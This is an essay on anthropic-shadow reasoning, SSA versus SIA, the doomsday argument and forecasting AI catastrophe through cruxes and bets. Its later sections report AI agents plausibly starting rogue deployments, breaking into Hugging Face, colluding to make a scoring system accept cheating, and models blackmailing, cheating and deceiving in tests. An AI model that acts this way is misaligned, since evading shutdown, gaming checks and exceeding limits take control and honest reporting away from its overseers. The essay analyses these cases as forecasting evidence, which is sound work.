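Thomas starts from the principle that what people should believe depends on the evidence they have, and that whether they could easily have had different evidence doesn't matter in itself. His version of the model has one Earthling in each generation. Before each generation, an eruption occurs with chance P, and life survives an eruption with chance Q. Jack, the nth Earthling, knows Q and counts the eruptions in the geological record. Thomas argues that if the record is long enough, Jack should become confident that P is close to the frequency of eruptions in it.

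Thomas accepts that the selection effect exists. Given that life has survived, the record probably contains unusually few eruptions, which suggests that the true rate is higher than the observed one. But life's survival is also evidence of a low rate, and the two effects cancel.

Suppose the record covers 11 periods and contains one eruption, and that each eruption has a 90% chance of killing everyone. Here is how two possible values of P compare:

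| Probability | If P = 1/2 | If P = 1/11 | Which value this favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life survives all 11 periods | 0.14% | 39% | 1/11, by 281 to 1 |
| The record has exactly one eruption, given survival | 39% | 9.9% | 1/2, by 3.9 to 1 |
| Both | 0.054% | 3.9% | 1/11, by 72 to 1 |

Someone who considered only the second row would think that eruptions were common. Thomas compares this to base-rate neglect, the mistake of interpreting a medical test without asking how common the disease is. If Jack knew that P was 1/2, he should expect a survivor's record to show eruptions in about one period out of 11. But if he doesn't know P and sees one eruption in 11 periods, he shouldn't conclude that P is 1/2, because if P were 1/2, he would almost certainly not exist.

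The 72 to 1 in the last row is also what Jack would get if eruptions were harmless. The probability of k eruptions in n periods, all of them survived, is:

(number of ways to arrange k eruptions in n periods) × Pᵏ(1 − P)ⁿ⁻ᵏ × Qᵏ

The deadliness of eruptions enters only through Qᵏ, which is the same for every value of P and so drops out of the comparison.

If Q is zero, Jack is bound to find an empty record. Thomas thinks Jack should still be confident that P is close to zero. The observed frequency of zero is probably an underestimate, but so is the frequency of heads for a coin that has landed tails a thousand times in a row.

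Thomas finds the same mistake in a 2019 paper by Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, who estimated the natural extinction rate from the roughly 200,000 years that *Homo sapiens* has existed. Taken at face value, that record favors an annual risk of one in 100 million over one of seven in 100,000 by a factor of a million. They worried that humans might need a long time to become able to study their own past. If that took the whole 200,000 years, their corrected calculation would give the record no weight. But surviving long enough to become such observers is also evidence of a low risk, and when Thomas includes it, he recovers the original result. He makes a similar change to Tegmark and Bostrom's calculation. Using all the evidence in their model raises the minimum average time between vacuum decays from 2.5 billion to 4.5 billion years, which means their attempt to remove a bias had overstated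 the danger.

### The net, the dog and the Martian

Much of the objection's appeal comes from cases like this one. Sarah fishes in a pond using a net with six-inch holes and catches only fish longer than six inches. She learns little or nothing about whether the pond has smaller fish. Likewise, it seems that people who could never find a fatal eruption in their past learn nothing from not finding one about how often such eruptions happen.

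In Thomas's variation, Sarah knows that someone designed the net to catch every fish in the pond. The size of the holes is then strong evidence that there are no small fish. She still couldn't have caught a small fish, so that can't be what made her evidence worthless in the first case. The two cases differ in whether the fact that restricts her observations, the size of the holes, is itself informative. Jack's survival also restricts what he can observe, but it is informative because it is more probable if eruptions are rare.

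A study of diet can go wrong in the same way. If David seeks out ten centenarians who follow a Mediterranean diet, he learns little from the fact that none of them died of a heart attack before 100. If he had picked ten people at random when they were young and they had all reached 100, he would have good evidence for the diet.

Thomas moves from an ordinary coin to Jack's case through two intermediate cases. In the first, Jacob flips a coin many times to measure its bias while his dog Gemma watches. Each time the coin lands heads, there is a known chance that she barks, but she never does. Heads represents an eruption, and a bark represents a fatal eruption. Once Jacob has counted the heads, Gemma's silence tells him nothing more about the coin. Nobody's existence depends on whether she barks, so the case isolates the arithmetic.

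In the second case, Jill lives on Mars, where there is no risk of extinction, and studies the history of eruptions on Earth. If an eruption had killed everyone on Earth, she could have found out. Comparing her with Jacob shows whether it matters that eruptions affect how many people ever live, and comparing her with Jack shows whether it matters that the observer's own existence was at stake.

Jack and Jill can share nearly all their evidence, including the number of eruptions and the fact that they both exist. The only important exception is that Jack knows he is Jack and Jill knows she is Jill. Whatever the value of P, their shared evidence leaves exactly two people Jack could be, so learning which one he is doesn't favour any value of P over another. If Jill should believe that fatal eruptions are rare, Jack should too.

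The step from Jacob to Jill is easier to dispute. If Jill starts out not knowing which person in the world she is, she is more likely to turn out to be Jill in a world with few people. Learning that she is Jill would therefore favour worlds with fewer people, and the number of people depends on the eruptions. Thomas replies that in ordinary situations people should match their beliefs to the known chances, without first having to solve puzzles about personal identity. He expects this to be controversial, but without some such principle, even everyday reasoning about a coin flip would depend on how many people the flip might eventually create.

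In *Against Anthropic Shadow* (2022), Toby Crisford tests the objection with a decision. You pick one of two guns at random and play Russian roulette. One gun fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other once in 1,000. You survive and must play again. If survival tells you nothing about which gun you hold, you should be willing to switch guns for a trivial reward. But someone who always switches has about a one in 1,000 chance of surviving both rounds, because they are certain to use the dangerous gun once. Someone who keeps the same gun has about a 50% chance. The example helped change the mind of Jonas Moss, a commenter who had argued that survivors learn nothing about which gun they hold.

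Will Howard changed his mind in a similar way in the discussion of Thomas's paper. He had imagined a game in which players draw balls from a jar and die if they draw a red one. Every player still in the game has seen no red balls, so he thought they would all be overconfident about the next draw. He then simulated the game and found that ordinary Bayesian updating was the players' best strategy. More players survive when red balls are rare, and the likelihood ratio already accounts for this.

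### Two ways of counting observers

Philosophers have two main rules for reasoning about one's own place among observers. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were a random member of a reference class, a chosen set of the observers who actually exist. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), you also treat a possible world as more probable the more observers it contains. The two rules often conflict, but both imply that there is no anthropic shadow in an example by the AI researcher Jessica Taylor.

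The example has one inhabited planet. A cold war there would have either a 99% or a 10% chance of causing extinction, and each is equally likely beforehand. Whether a cold war takes place is also an even chance. A billion people live before it, and another billion live after it if humanity survives. People who remember a cold war can rule out the worlds that never had one. For those who live afterwards, the calculation is:

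| | 99% risk | 10% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that a cold war happens and humanity survives it | 0.25% | 22.5% |
| Share of that world's people who live afterwards | Half | Half |
| Weight under SSA (probability × share) | 0.125% | 11.25% |
| Number of people who live afterwards | 1 billion | 1 billion |
| Weight under SIA (probability × number) | 2.5 million | 225 million |

SSA and SIA both give odds of 90 to 1 in favour of the lower risk, so the probability of the higher risk is about 1.1%. They differ only before accounting for survival, when SSA gives the higher risk a probability of 50% and SIA gives it a lower probability, 43.6%, because dangerous worlds tend to have fewer people. The difference then disappears because the two worlds in which people survived a cold war have equal populations.

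### When there are many planets

The rules can disagree if other planets have people too. Suppose that a universe contains 100 planets like Taylor's, all with a cold war and all with the same level of risk. On average, one planet survives if the risk is 99%, and 90 survive if it is 10%. The survivors' odds now depend on the rule and the reference class:

| Rule | What it compares | 99% risk | 10% risk | Odds for the lower risk |
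|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIA | Number of people living after the cold war | 1 billion | 90 billion | 90 to 1 |
| SSA, with everyone in the reference class | Share of people living after it | 1 in 101 | 90 in 190 | 48 to 1 |
| SSA, with only those living after it in the reference class | Share of people living after it | All | All | 1 to 1 |

The last row shows the full anthropic shadow. If you could only have been a survivor, and the universe is large enough to contain survivors at any level of risk, your survival isn't evidence about how high the risk is, just as with David's hand-picked centenarians.

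Crisford could defend the anthropic shadow only by assuming both that there are many inhabited planets and that the reference class is limited to observers at the same point in their planet's history. The first assumption may well be true, but the second is harder to justify, and it is unclear what "the same point" would mean for aliens. Bostrom, who helped introduce the shadow, proposed that anthropic conclusions deserve scientific respect only if they hold across a range of reference classes. Crisford cites this test, and the shadow fails it. There is still no agreed way to choose the class, and *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026) treats the choice of population as a central difficulty for inferences about life elsewhere.

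Even with SSA, the effect of other planets is usually modest. Lukas Finnveden, another commenter on Thomas's paper, worked out a case with two planets where the risk per period is either 50% or 10%. Surviving one period lowers the probability that the risk is the higher one from 50% to 38.5% under SSA and to 35.7% under SIA. He also noted that the difference disappears if each universe contains both dangerous and safe planets, because most survivors in any universe would be on the safe ones. The risk of nuclear war might vary between planets in this way, but the risk of vacuum decay depends on physical laws that apply to all of them.

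### Turchin's defence

Turchin (2022) defends a limited version of the anthropic shadow in *A Pin and a Balloon*. He accepts that the self-indication assumption (SIA) is a strong argument against extreme cases, such as vacuum decay every 10,000 years, because far more observers would live in universes without such frequent decay. But he thinks a weaker bias remains.

One of his reasons is that dangerous planets may greatly outnumber safe ones. If there are 10,000 planets with a 1% chance of survival and 10 that are certain to survive, about 100 of the dangerous planets will still have life, compared with 10 of the safe ones. Most observers would then be on dangerous planets that had survived by luck. Another is that there may be no completely safe planets with intelligent life. Impacts may have created the Moon, brought water to the Earth and cleared the way for mammals, so any planet that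 could produce people might also have dangerous asteroids. More generally, the conditions that favour life may also bring danger, for instance if life spreads more easily where stars are close together.

These are serious reasons to worry about natural disasters, but they don't show that survivors learn nothing. In the example with 10,010 planets, the odds that a given planet is dangerous start at 1,000 to 1 and drop to 10 to 1 after it survives, which is the hundredfold change that ordinary updating requires. The survivors should still be pessimistic only because they had such strong reasons for pessimism to begin with, and Thomas's argument allows for that.

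Turchin's proposal about reference classes challenges Thomas more directly. It counts only "qualified observers", people who can understand the anthropic shadow and think about related topics. Very few existed before the late twentieth century, so Turchin argues that the long history of earlier humans doesn't count as a record of observers surviving. But a geologist who had never heard of the shadow could still use that history as evidence about eruptions.

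Turchin grants that survival is evidence about nuclear war even on his own definition of qualified observers. Such observers have existed for most of the nuclear age, since anthropic reasoning dates from the early 1970s. He treats a nuclear war as equivalent to their extinction because it would destroy the largest university centres. If nuclear wars typically came within about ten years, people would be unlikely to be discussing the matter after more than 75 years without one. He therefore thinks the record favours an interval of about 100 years over one of 10.

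Even a strong shadow could also leave the near-term risk small. Turchin imagines a disaster that has an even chance of sterilising the Earth in any 100 million years. The chance of life lasting 4.5 billion years would be about one in 35 trillion, yet the risk over the next four years would be only about three in 100 million. He mainly fears that human activity could set off a long-overdue disaster, as a pin bursts an overinflated balloon. He applies this to runaway global warming, since the climate may be closer to a tipping point than its safe past suggests.

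The idea still has supporters, including akarlin (2025), whose *Anthropic Shadow Geopolitics* applies it to world politics. A commenter compared the idea to believing that God-given psychic powers protect civilisation. That comparison would be fair if someone expected survivors' luck to continue, but Tegmark and Bostrom wrote that if the Earth had merely been lucky, its prospects would be bleak.

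### The doomsday argument

People often confuse the anthropic shadow with the doomsday argument, which concerns how many people are still to come. Suppose there will be either a billion or a trillion humans in total, with equal probability, and you know you are among the first billion. Under SSA, your chance of having your exact place in the order of births is one in a billion if the total is a billion, and one in a trillion if it is a trillion. The odds are therefore 1,000 to 1 that humanity will end early. Under SIA, the larger total starts out 1,000 times as likely as the smaller one, which cancels this out.

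The doomsday argument doesn't depend on any record of past disasters. *Universal Doomsday* (2013) finds that the traditional version fails if there are many civilisations, because each one contains the same number of people in your position, whether it lasts or not. A modified version still works, but it supports only mild pessimism for many reasonable starting beliefs. *Apocalypse Now?* (2016) is much gloomier, concluding that the annual risk of global catastrophe is above 0.2%. At exactly 0.2% a year, the risk from 2026 to 2100 would be about 14%, close to the tournament experts' 12% for an AI catastrophe, although the reasoning has nothing to do with AI. Anyone who rejects the self-sampling assumption (SSA) has little reason to accept the 0.2% figure.

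An example from the discussion of Thomas's paper separates the two arguments. The world lasts at most two periods, and the risk of extinction at the end of the first is equally likely to be 50% or zero. During the first period, SSA gives the dangerous possibility a probability of 60%, following the doomsday argument, because a larger share of the people in dangerous worlds live early. SIA gives it 50%. If people reach the second period, both rules give it one in three, so survival removes SSA's extra pessimism and counts as evidence in the ordinary way.

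The rules can still disagree after survival if there may be more people to come. In another version, the risk of extinction is either 50% or 10% a year. If the world can last at most two years, the probability of the higher risk drops from 50% to 36% in the second year under both rules. If the world might last three years, the second-year probability is 40% under SSA and still 36% under SIA. Surviving the first year is evidence of safety under both rules, and the difference comes from the possible third year.

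### What follows for a survived date

*Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* applies the selection objection to predictions of doom that didn't come true. If Thomas is right, people can take comfort from such failures, but only in proportion to the probability those predictions gave to the end of the world.

This dispute makes little difference for most published forecasts. Suppose an observer starts out thinking that the tournament's AI experts and its superforecasters are equally likely to be right about the chance of extinction from AI by 2030. After a safe 2030, the observer would be 49.995% confident in the experts' figure if Thomas is right, and 50% confident if survival carries no information. The dispute matters much more for a forecaster who had given a 90% chance of extinction by that date. They would lose most of their credibility on Thomas's view but none if the objection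 is correct, in which case they could go on predicting imminent extinction every few years.

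## Testing long-run estimates with questions that resolve sooner

An observer can use nearer forecasts to choose between two long-run estimates before a catastrophe happens or the distant date passes. People who disagree about AI in 2100 often disagree about AI in 2030 too, and someone will be around to check most of the nearer forecasts whatever the outcome. These questions avoid the problem of paying forecasters after extinction and the dispute over what survivors can learn from surviving.

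In the 2023 project that brought together people who disagreed about AI, Rosenberg and colleagues asked whether evaluators would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI systems could plan their own replication, acquire resources and evade shutdown. The median probability was 25% in the concerned group and 1% among the skeptics. Because a yes is 25 times as probable on the concerned group's forecast, it would raise an observer's confidence in that forecast from 50% to 96%. A no would lower it to 43%. In the comparison between the tournament's experts and superforecasters, reaching 2030 without an AI catastrophe would lower an observer's confidence in the experts' forecast only from 50% to 49.9%.

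However, someone could correctly predict that AI will learn to evade shutdown by 2030 and still be wrong that it will kill everyone by 2100. To connect the two predictions, forecasters have to estimate how likely a catastrophe would be if the answer to the short-term question were yes, and if it were no. If the two estimates differ, the short-term question is a crux, meaning a question that resolves soon and whose answer would change someone's long-run estimate.

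### How much a crux is worth

A good crux needs a real chance of going either way as well as a large effect on the estimate. The Forecasting Research Institute combines the two in a measure called value of information. Write U for the ultimate question, which in the project was whether AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, and C for the crux. Rosenberg and colleagues describe a calculation that amounts to this:

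VOI = P(C) × D(P(U | C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U | not C), P(U))

D(q, p) = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

The logarithms are to base 10. D measures how much a forecaster's log score improves by moving from probability p to probability q, if q is right. The log score is a proper scoring rule that takes the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. The researchers preferred it because many participants had very low estimates, and they thought a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% often mattered more than a rise from 15% to 18%.

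Take a forecaster who puts the risk by 2100 at 25% and sees a 20% chance of some encouraging event by 2030. If the event happens, her estimate drops to 6.2%. If it doesn't, her estimate rises to 29.7%. The two possible estimates, weighted by their probabilities, average out to 25%, as they must. D is 0.054 for the large drop and 0.0025 for the small rise, so the value of information is:

0.2 × 0.054 + 0.8 × 0.0025 ≈ 0.013

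That number should be compared with the maximum, which is the value of learning the answer to U itself. For someone at 25%, the maximum is 0.244, so the crux is worth about 5% of it, even though her estimate would move by nearly 19 percentage points if the crux resolved one way and nearly 5 if it resolved the other. Knowing how the crux resolved would improve her expected Brier score on U from 0.1875 to about 0.179.

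The same formula can be applied to the question of whether a catastrophe happens by an earlier date. The tournament's median expert gave a 12% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 and a 0.35% chance of one by 2030. For that expert, learning whether a catastrophe happens by 2030 is worth about 2% of the maximum, which looks respectable. But more than 99% of that value comes from the 0.35% chance that it happens. If there is no catastrophe by 2030, the expert learns almost nothing. Value of information is an average over the possible answers, taken before the answer is known, so a question can score well because of a very unlikely answer.

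A related measure, value of discrimination, gives the amount by which an answer should reduce the disagreement between two people. Their disagreement is what each would gain by adopting the other's estimate if the other were right:

J(a, b) = D(a, b) + D(b, a)

VOD = J now − [w × J if C happens + (1 − w) × J if C does not happen]

Here w is a compromise between the two people's probabilities for the crux, which the researchers calculate from the geometric mean of their odds. The crux is convergent if the result is positive, meaning the pair should disagree less once it resolves, and divergent if the result is negative.

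In the report's illustration, Alice is 99% sure that artificial general intelligence is coming and puts the risk of doom at 60% whether or not it does. Bob gives it a 1% chance of coming and puts the risk at 1%, but would raise his risk estimate to 60% if it came. Their disagreement is now 1.28. It would vanish if the technology arrived and grow to about 1.5 if it didn't. Since w is 50%, they should expect their disagreement to shrink by about two-fifths, a reduction that cruxes in real disputes rarely match.

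### Eight weeks of argument

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together, usually with a moderator, to agree on what evidence should change their minds. The institute ran this one in April and May 2023. It chose 11 skeptics, nine superforecasters and two domain experts, who had put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 below 1% in the 2022 tournament. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, had recommended many of them.

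The median skeptic put in 80 hours, and the median concerned participant put in 31. The skeptics read a set of essays arguing that AI could make this the most important century in history, and most of them attended question sessions with specialists in AI risk. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, in which they summarised each other's views before looking for cruxes. The participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas. The researchers turned the most promising into 33 questions to be forecast in ten minutes each and four to be forecast in about an hour each.

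The concerned group's median estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% at the start to 20% at the end, while the skeptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The arguments accounted for little of this small convergence. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, three of them because politicians and the public had begun to take the danger seriously after the release of GPT-4.

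When the researchers asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the medians were 32% and 1%, so the gap wasn't just about whether a few people might survive in remote places. Simple ignorance of the opposing case is also a poor explanation, since each side could summarise the other's best arguments in terms the other would mostly have accepted, though a deeper kind of understanding may take longer than eight weeks.

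Such stubbornness is common in adversarial collaborations. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a 2025 study of scholars who had taken part in them, found that about 34% reported some change of belief, 24% reported none, and 41% gave answers that the researchers classed as complicated. Those scholars could run experiments together, whereas the participants in 2023 could only forecast what they would observe by 2030.

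These are the group medians for a selection of the questions, with the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 that participants would give after each answer:

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of yes | Concerned: risk if yes / if no | Skeptics: chance of yes | Skeptics: risk if yes / if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% | 1% / 0.1% |
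| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 6% / 32.4% | 3% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| The tournament's median superforecaster puts the risk at 5% or more | 30% | 28% / 16.7% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Two major powers formally at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% / 18.9% | 2% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
| AI solves one of a list of famous mathematical problems | 10% | 20% / 23.8% | 20% | 0.12% / 0.1% |
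| US growth averages 4% or more from 2023 | 25% | 25% / 25% | 10% | 0.1% / 0.1% |

Each figure is a separate median, so no row describes a single person's view. With only 11 people in each group, much of the ranking is noise. When the researchers redrew their samples at random, only a few of the top questions reliably kept their places.

Among the questions that resolve by 2030, the most informative one for each group was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. The skeptics would revise their estimates if superforecasters became worried, but the median skeptic wouldn't do so at all if leading alignment researchers became less worried. One skeptic explained that those researchers "seem to think very differently to me". For the concerned group, alignment researchers becoming less worried would be among the best news on the list. The question is therefore divergent. In the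 pair used to illustrate it, one person put the risk at 30% and the other at one in a billion. The most likely answer is no, which would raise the first estimate to 33.8% and leave the second unchanged.

The mathematics question has already resolved. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-found solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which was on the list. The skeptics had thought such a result twice as likely as the concerned group had. The question was a clear and impressive test of what AI can do, but it was a bad crux because, by the forecasters' own conditional forecasts, almost none of them should now change their estimates for 2100 much.

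Rosenberg and colleagues also did not ask how participants would react to several answers at once. If ten questions each removed 5% of the remaining disagreement, together they would remove about 40%. The real figure could well be lower, because the events overlap. For instance, evaluators would probably find an AI dangerous if it wrote and released better AI without permission.

### The best shared crux

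The question about dangerous abilities did the most to narrow the disagreement between the two sides. Counting both its ten-minute and one-hour versions, it was the best convergent crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one skeptic and one concerned participant. No other question was best for more than seven pairs.

The typical pair, whom the report calls Blake and Yael, shows how modest the effect is. Blake, a skeptic, put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2% and the chance of a yes at 15%. Yael put them at 22.9% and 31.5%:

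| | Blake's risk | Yael's risk | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | 0.2% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

The compromise probability of a yes is 22%, and the formula gives a 5.35% reduction in disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues convert this to a 1.2-percentage-point reduction in the gap, while weighting the two possible gaps directly gives about 1.0. A yes would widen the gap, so the expected convergence comes from the more likely case, in which evaluators find nothing and Yael becomes somewhat less worried.

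Even the single point depends on whose probabilities one uses. With Yael's 31.5%, the expected gap stays at 22.7 points, because Yael can't expect Yael's own estimate to fall on average. With Blake's 15%, it shrinks to 20.9, because Blake does expect Yael's estimate to fall. In the other direction, if the concerned group was right about how likely a yes was, the median skeptic would learn roughly a hundred times as much from this question as the skeptics expected to.

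The question resolves as yes only if METR or a similar project concludes that leading systems can devise effective strategies for replicating on their own, acquire resources effectively, and evade deactivation outside a controlled environment. The tests must take place in real conditions or close simulations of them. The evaluators set the standard for what counts as effective.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises an assessment of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026. METR concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. That comes close to the first criterion, though starting an unauthorised group of agents isn't quite replicating. On the second criterion, METR looked for several kinds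 of overreach, including acquiring or using forbidden resources, but an agent that does this may still be far from supporting itself. The agents clearly did not meet the third criterion, because they could not have hidden a large rogue deployment from an active investigation or kept one going against a determined effort to shut it down.

METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. A few months later, agents in an OpenAI security test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate test environments took part in unsanctioned activity, and that agents worked together for days to get the scoring system to accept their cheating. The agents were trying to improve their score rather than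 to survive, and the incident doesn't show that they could have kept running once people tried to stop them. Still, with four years left on the question, the skeptics' 1% now looks much too low.

If the question about evading deactivation formally resolves yes, that might settle less than it seems to, and people who agree on the question's wording can still draw opposite conclusions from the answer. In a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project, a reader pointed out that evading deactivation could mean something fairly easy, such as having spare copies that take over when one stops, or something far harder, such as surviving on other people's secured computers. One skeptic expected that the answer might be "Yes, but only barely" and lead people to strengthen their safeguards. A concerned participant said that a yes would be slightly reassuring, because it would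 mean that evaluators were good enough to catch the problem in time.

### Whether the case for doom makes predictions

The collaboration at least got worried people to say in advance what would reassure them. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue that Yudkowsky and Soares have not done this. Barnett and his co-authors founded Mechanize, which works on automating jobs with AI, and they begin by noting that critics accuse them of helping to destroy the world.

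Yudkowsky and Soares argue that present training methods will give AI systems strange preferences that nobody chose, and that such systems will kill everyone as a side effect once they are powerful enough. Barnett and colleagues respond that a theory about how training works should also predict something about the systems that training has already produced. They don't ask for a hostile superintelligence as proof, but they call a theory "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes predictions only about future superintelligence.

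Yudkowsky and Soares do offer some evidence from existing systems. Their online appendix lists models that blackmailed people in tests, cheated on programming tasks, praised Hitler, and flattered users or fed their delusions. They argue that this is what one would expect from alien drives. Barnett and colleagues answer that humans do everything on the list, so it fits human-like drives better. They add that such behaviour is rare, and that millions of people use AI every day without catching it plotting to kill them.

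Both sides are explaining the list after the fact. Using it as evidence would require knowing how probable each theory made cheating, flattery and blackmail before anyone saw them, and neither side gives such figures. Cheating to get a high score seems likely on almost any view of how training by reward works, so it favours neither theory by much, whether one calls the cheating human or alien.

The essay's two main complaints are also hard to maintain together at full strength. Barnett and colleagues object that the theory predicts nothing about present systems, and that it would most naturally predict murderous plotting, which people rarely if ever see. If the theory does predict plotting by today's models, it is testable and doing badly. If it doesn't, the absence of plotting isn't evidence against it. Barnett and colleagues could reply that the theory made the prediction and its defenders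 then disowned it. They do accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of a long habit of finding that new evidence was compatible with their views all along. That would be a fair criticism of the two men as forecasters, but it wouldn't show whether the theory is true.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect little early evidence because companies train a chatbot until it acts friendly, whatever its underlying goals are. Suppose friendly behaviour is 99% probable if AI systems are safe and 95% probable if they are dangerous. An observer who thought there was a 50% chance that they are dangerous would lower that only to 49% after seeing friendly behaviour. Barnett and colleagues compare this reasoning to suspecting that a coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office is trying to poison everyone. A generous coworker and a murderous one would both bring cookies, but nobody takes the murder theory seriously without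 specific evidence.

The comparison works because people know a lot about colleagues. Millions have brought in food, and almost none were poisoners. No such record exists for AI systems more powerful than people, and the two sides are arguing about its absence. But the reply creates a problem for Yudkowsky and Soares. If friendly behaviour can't count as evidence against their view because training would produce it anyway, their high confidence has to come almost entirely from theory, and long theoretical arguments can be wrong.

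If two theories give the same probability to everything anyone will see before superintelligence, the optimistic theory is as untested as the pessimistic one. Barnett and colleagues believe that developers can make AI safe by releasing successive versions and fixing what goes wrong, as engineers did with cars and planes. They cite how much better GPT models became at doing what users asked between GPT-1 and GPT-5. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that this approach works on systems too weak to resist correction. They say it will stop working on systems strong enough to resist, when engineers will have to succeed at the first attempt. Both sides would expect years of successful fixes to weaker systems, so those fixes wouldn't favor either theory.

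But part of this disagreement can be tested early. Barnett and colleagues doubt that there will be a sharp line between AI too weak to matter and AI too strong to stop. They point to Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut down but which couldn't take over the world either, and expect AI to pass through a long middle stage in which people can observe problems and correct them. METR's finding that agents could perhaps start a rogue deployment but not defend one is some evidence that such a stage exists. It doesn't show how long the stage will last, and METR also found agents routinely deceiving people or exceeding their limits when a task was hard. Outside artificial tests, however, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious steps to gain long-term power.

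One possible test, on which the two sides differ, is whether deception of this kind becomes rarer as developers work on it, or more common and harder to detect as the systems become more capable. If each side wrote down its probabilities for 2028 now, neither could later claim to have expected a result it had thought unlikely. The result would give a likelihood ratio, though it would not refute either side in Popper's strict sense.

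### Smaller disasters and near misses

Another approach is to look for smaller versions of the feared event. In the survey in MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts on average gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. The survey suits this approach because its threshold for a catastrophe is more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in damage.

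If the 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance of occurring by 2030, the chance of at least one catastrophic outcome by then would be 85%. An observer who initially gave even odds to this forecast and a rival forecast of no catastrophe would have 13% confidence in the first if no catastrophe occurred. If all 18 risks had the same causes and would occur together or not at all, the combined chance would be only 10%, and the observer's confidence would drop only to 47%. The averages alone do not show which case is closer to what the experts believed.

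The 18 figures also assume "business as usual", in which governments and companies take no new measures against AI risks. When the experts answered again assuming cost-effective measures, five risks stayed above 10%. If serious new safeguards were adopted and the harms had not occurred by 2030, the experts could reasonably say that their first forecasts had not been tested. Even without new safeguards, some of the harms would be hard to resolve. Analysts can estimate damage in dollars, but the survey also includes the collapse of privacy, and people already disagree about whether that has happened.

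Suppose the questions resolve and the experts prove too pessimistic. How much that should lower an estimate of the chance that a tenth of humanity dies depends on how quickly the chance of a disaster falls as its size increases. Say there is a 10% chance by 2030 of an AI disaster that kills at least a million people. The tournament's threshold of about 800 million deaths is 800 times as high. If the chance is inversely proportional to size, the chance of a disaster that large is about 0.01%. If it is inversely proportional to the square root of size, the chance is about 0.35%. These happen to match the superforecasters' and the experts' medians for 2030, so the choice of rule is enough to reproduce the gap between the two medians.

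There may be no such rule for AI. MIT's experts still put five risks above 10% with cost-effective measures, including environmental harm and rising inequality, neither of which is a small version of an AI takeover. Fraud, cyberattacks and job losses could become much more or less common without providing much evidence about whether a superintelligent system would turn on people. AI-assisted weapons are a better case for such a rule, because an attack that kills a million people and one that kills a billion might begin in the same way.

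Near misses raise a similar difficulty. The risk of catastrophe from some kind of failure is roughly the frequency of near misses multiplied by the chance that one becomes a catastrophe. Near misses show that their frequency is not zero, but they are much less informative about that chance. After ten near misses that all ended harmlessly, the 95% convention would still allow a chance as high as 26% that the next one ends in catastrophe. Optimists can point out that the safeguards held every time, while pessimists can cite the same record to show how often the safeguards were needed.

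Participants in the 2023 project disagreed about whether such events should raise or lower their estimates. The researchers asked about "escalating warning shots", in which AI first causes at least 10,000 deaths or $1 billion in damage within three days, and then, within three years, at least 100,000 deaths or $10 billion in damage. These events would raise the median skeptic's estimate from 0.1% to 1.3%. The concerned group started with a median estimate of 25%. Its median if the events occurred was 37% in the ten-minute version of the question and 17% in the one-hour version, although the wording was nearly the same.

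With 11 people, some of that reversal could be chance, but both reactions make sense. Two AI disasters in three years would show that the systems were dangerous and that people had failed to fix them after the first. The disasters might also frighten governments into acting in time, and three members of the group had already lowered their estimates in 2023 because of a much milder political reaction. The Hugging Face break-in was far smaller than the events in this question, but observers can also interpret it either as evidence of danger or as a warning that might lead governments to act.

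### A bet on growth

Both sides of the 2026 wager in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* expect to be able to collect. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others have staked $60,000 on very fast US growth by the end of 2033, and the economist Benjamin Moll and one other person have staked $240,000 against it. MacAskill's side wins if real GDP per person in any quarter is at least 15% above the highest level it had reached by a year earlier. Measuring from that peak keeps a rebound from a recession from counting.

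At odds of 4 to 1, the bet breaks even at a probability of 20%. It is a cleaner measure of beliefs than the end-of-the-world bets because nobody pays in advance and the stakes are adjusted for inflation. Still, those betting on fast growth would collect in an economy that had just become much richer, when an extra dollar might matter less to them, so they may need to think the chance is somewhat above 20% to accept the bet. MacAskill's winnings would go to a charity that works on AI safety or on reducing existential risk.

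The bet doesn't mention catastrophe, and to use it as a test of long-run risk an observer has to supply the connection:

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe | fast growth) × P(fast growth) + P(catastrophe | no fast growth) × P(no fast growth)

If the two conditional probabilities are equal, the result of the bet doesn't change the estimate of risk. If they differ, whether the estimate rises or falls depends on which is higher. For example, two people might both accept the 20% chance of fast growth. One thinks growth on this scale would mean that dangerous AI had arrived, and puts the risk of catastrophe by 2100 at 30% with fast growth and 10% without it. The other thinks it would mean that people had learned to control powerful AI, and puts the risk at 5% with fast growth and 12% without it. Their overall estimates start out close together, at 14% and 10.6%. If Moll's side wins, the first person's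 estimate falls to 10% and the second's rises to 12%.

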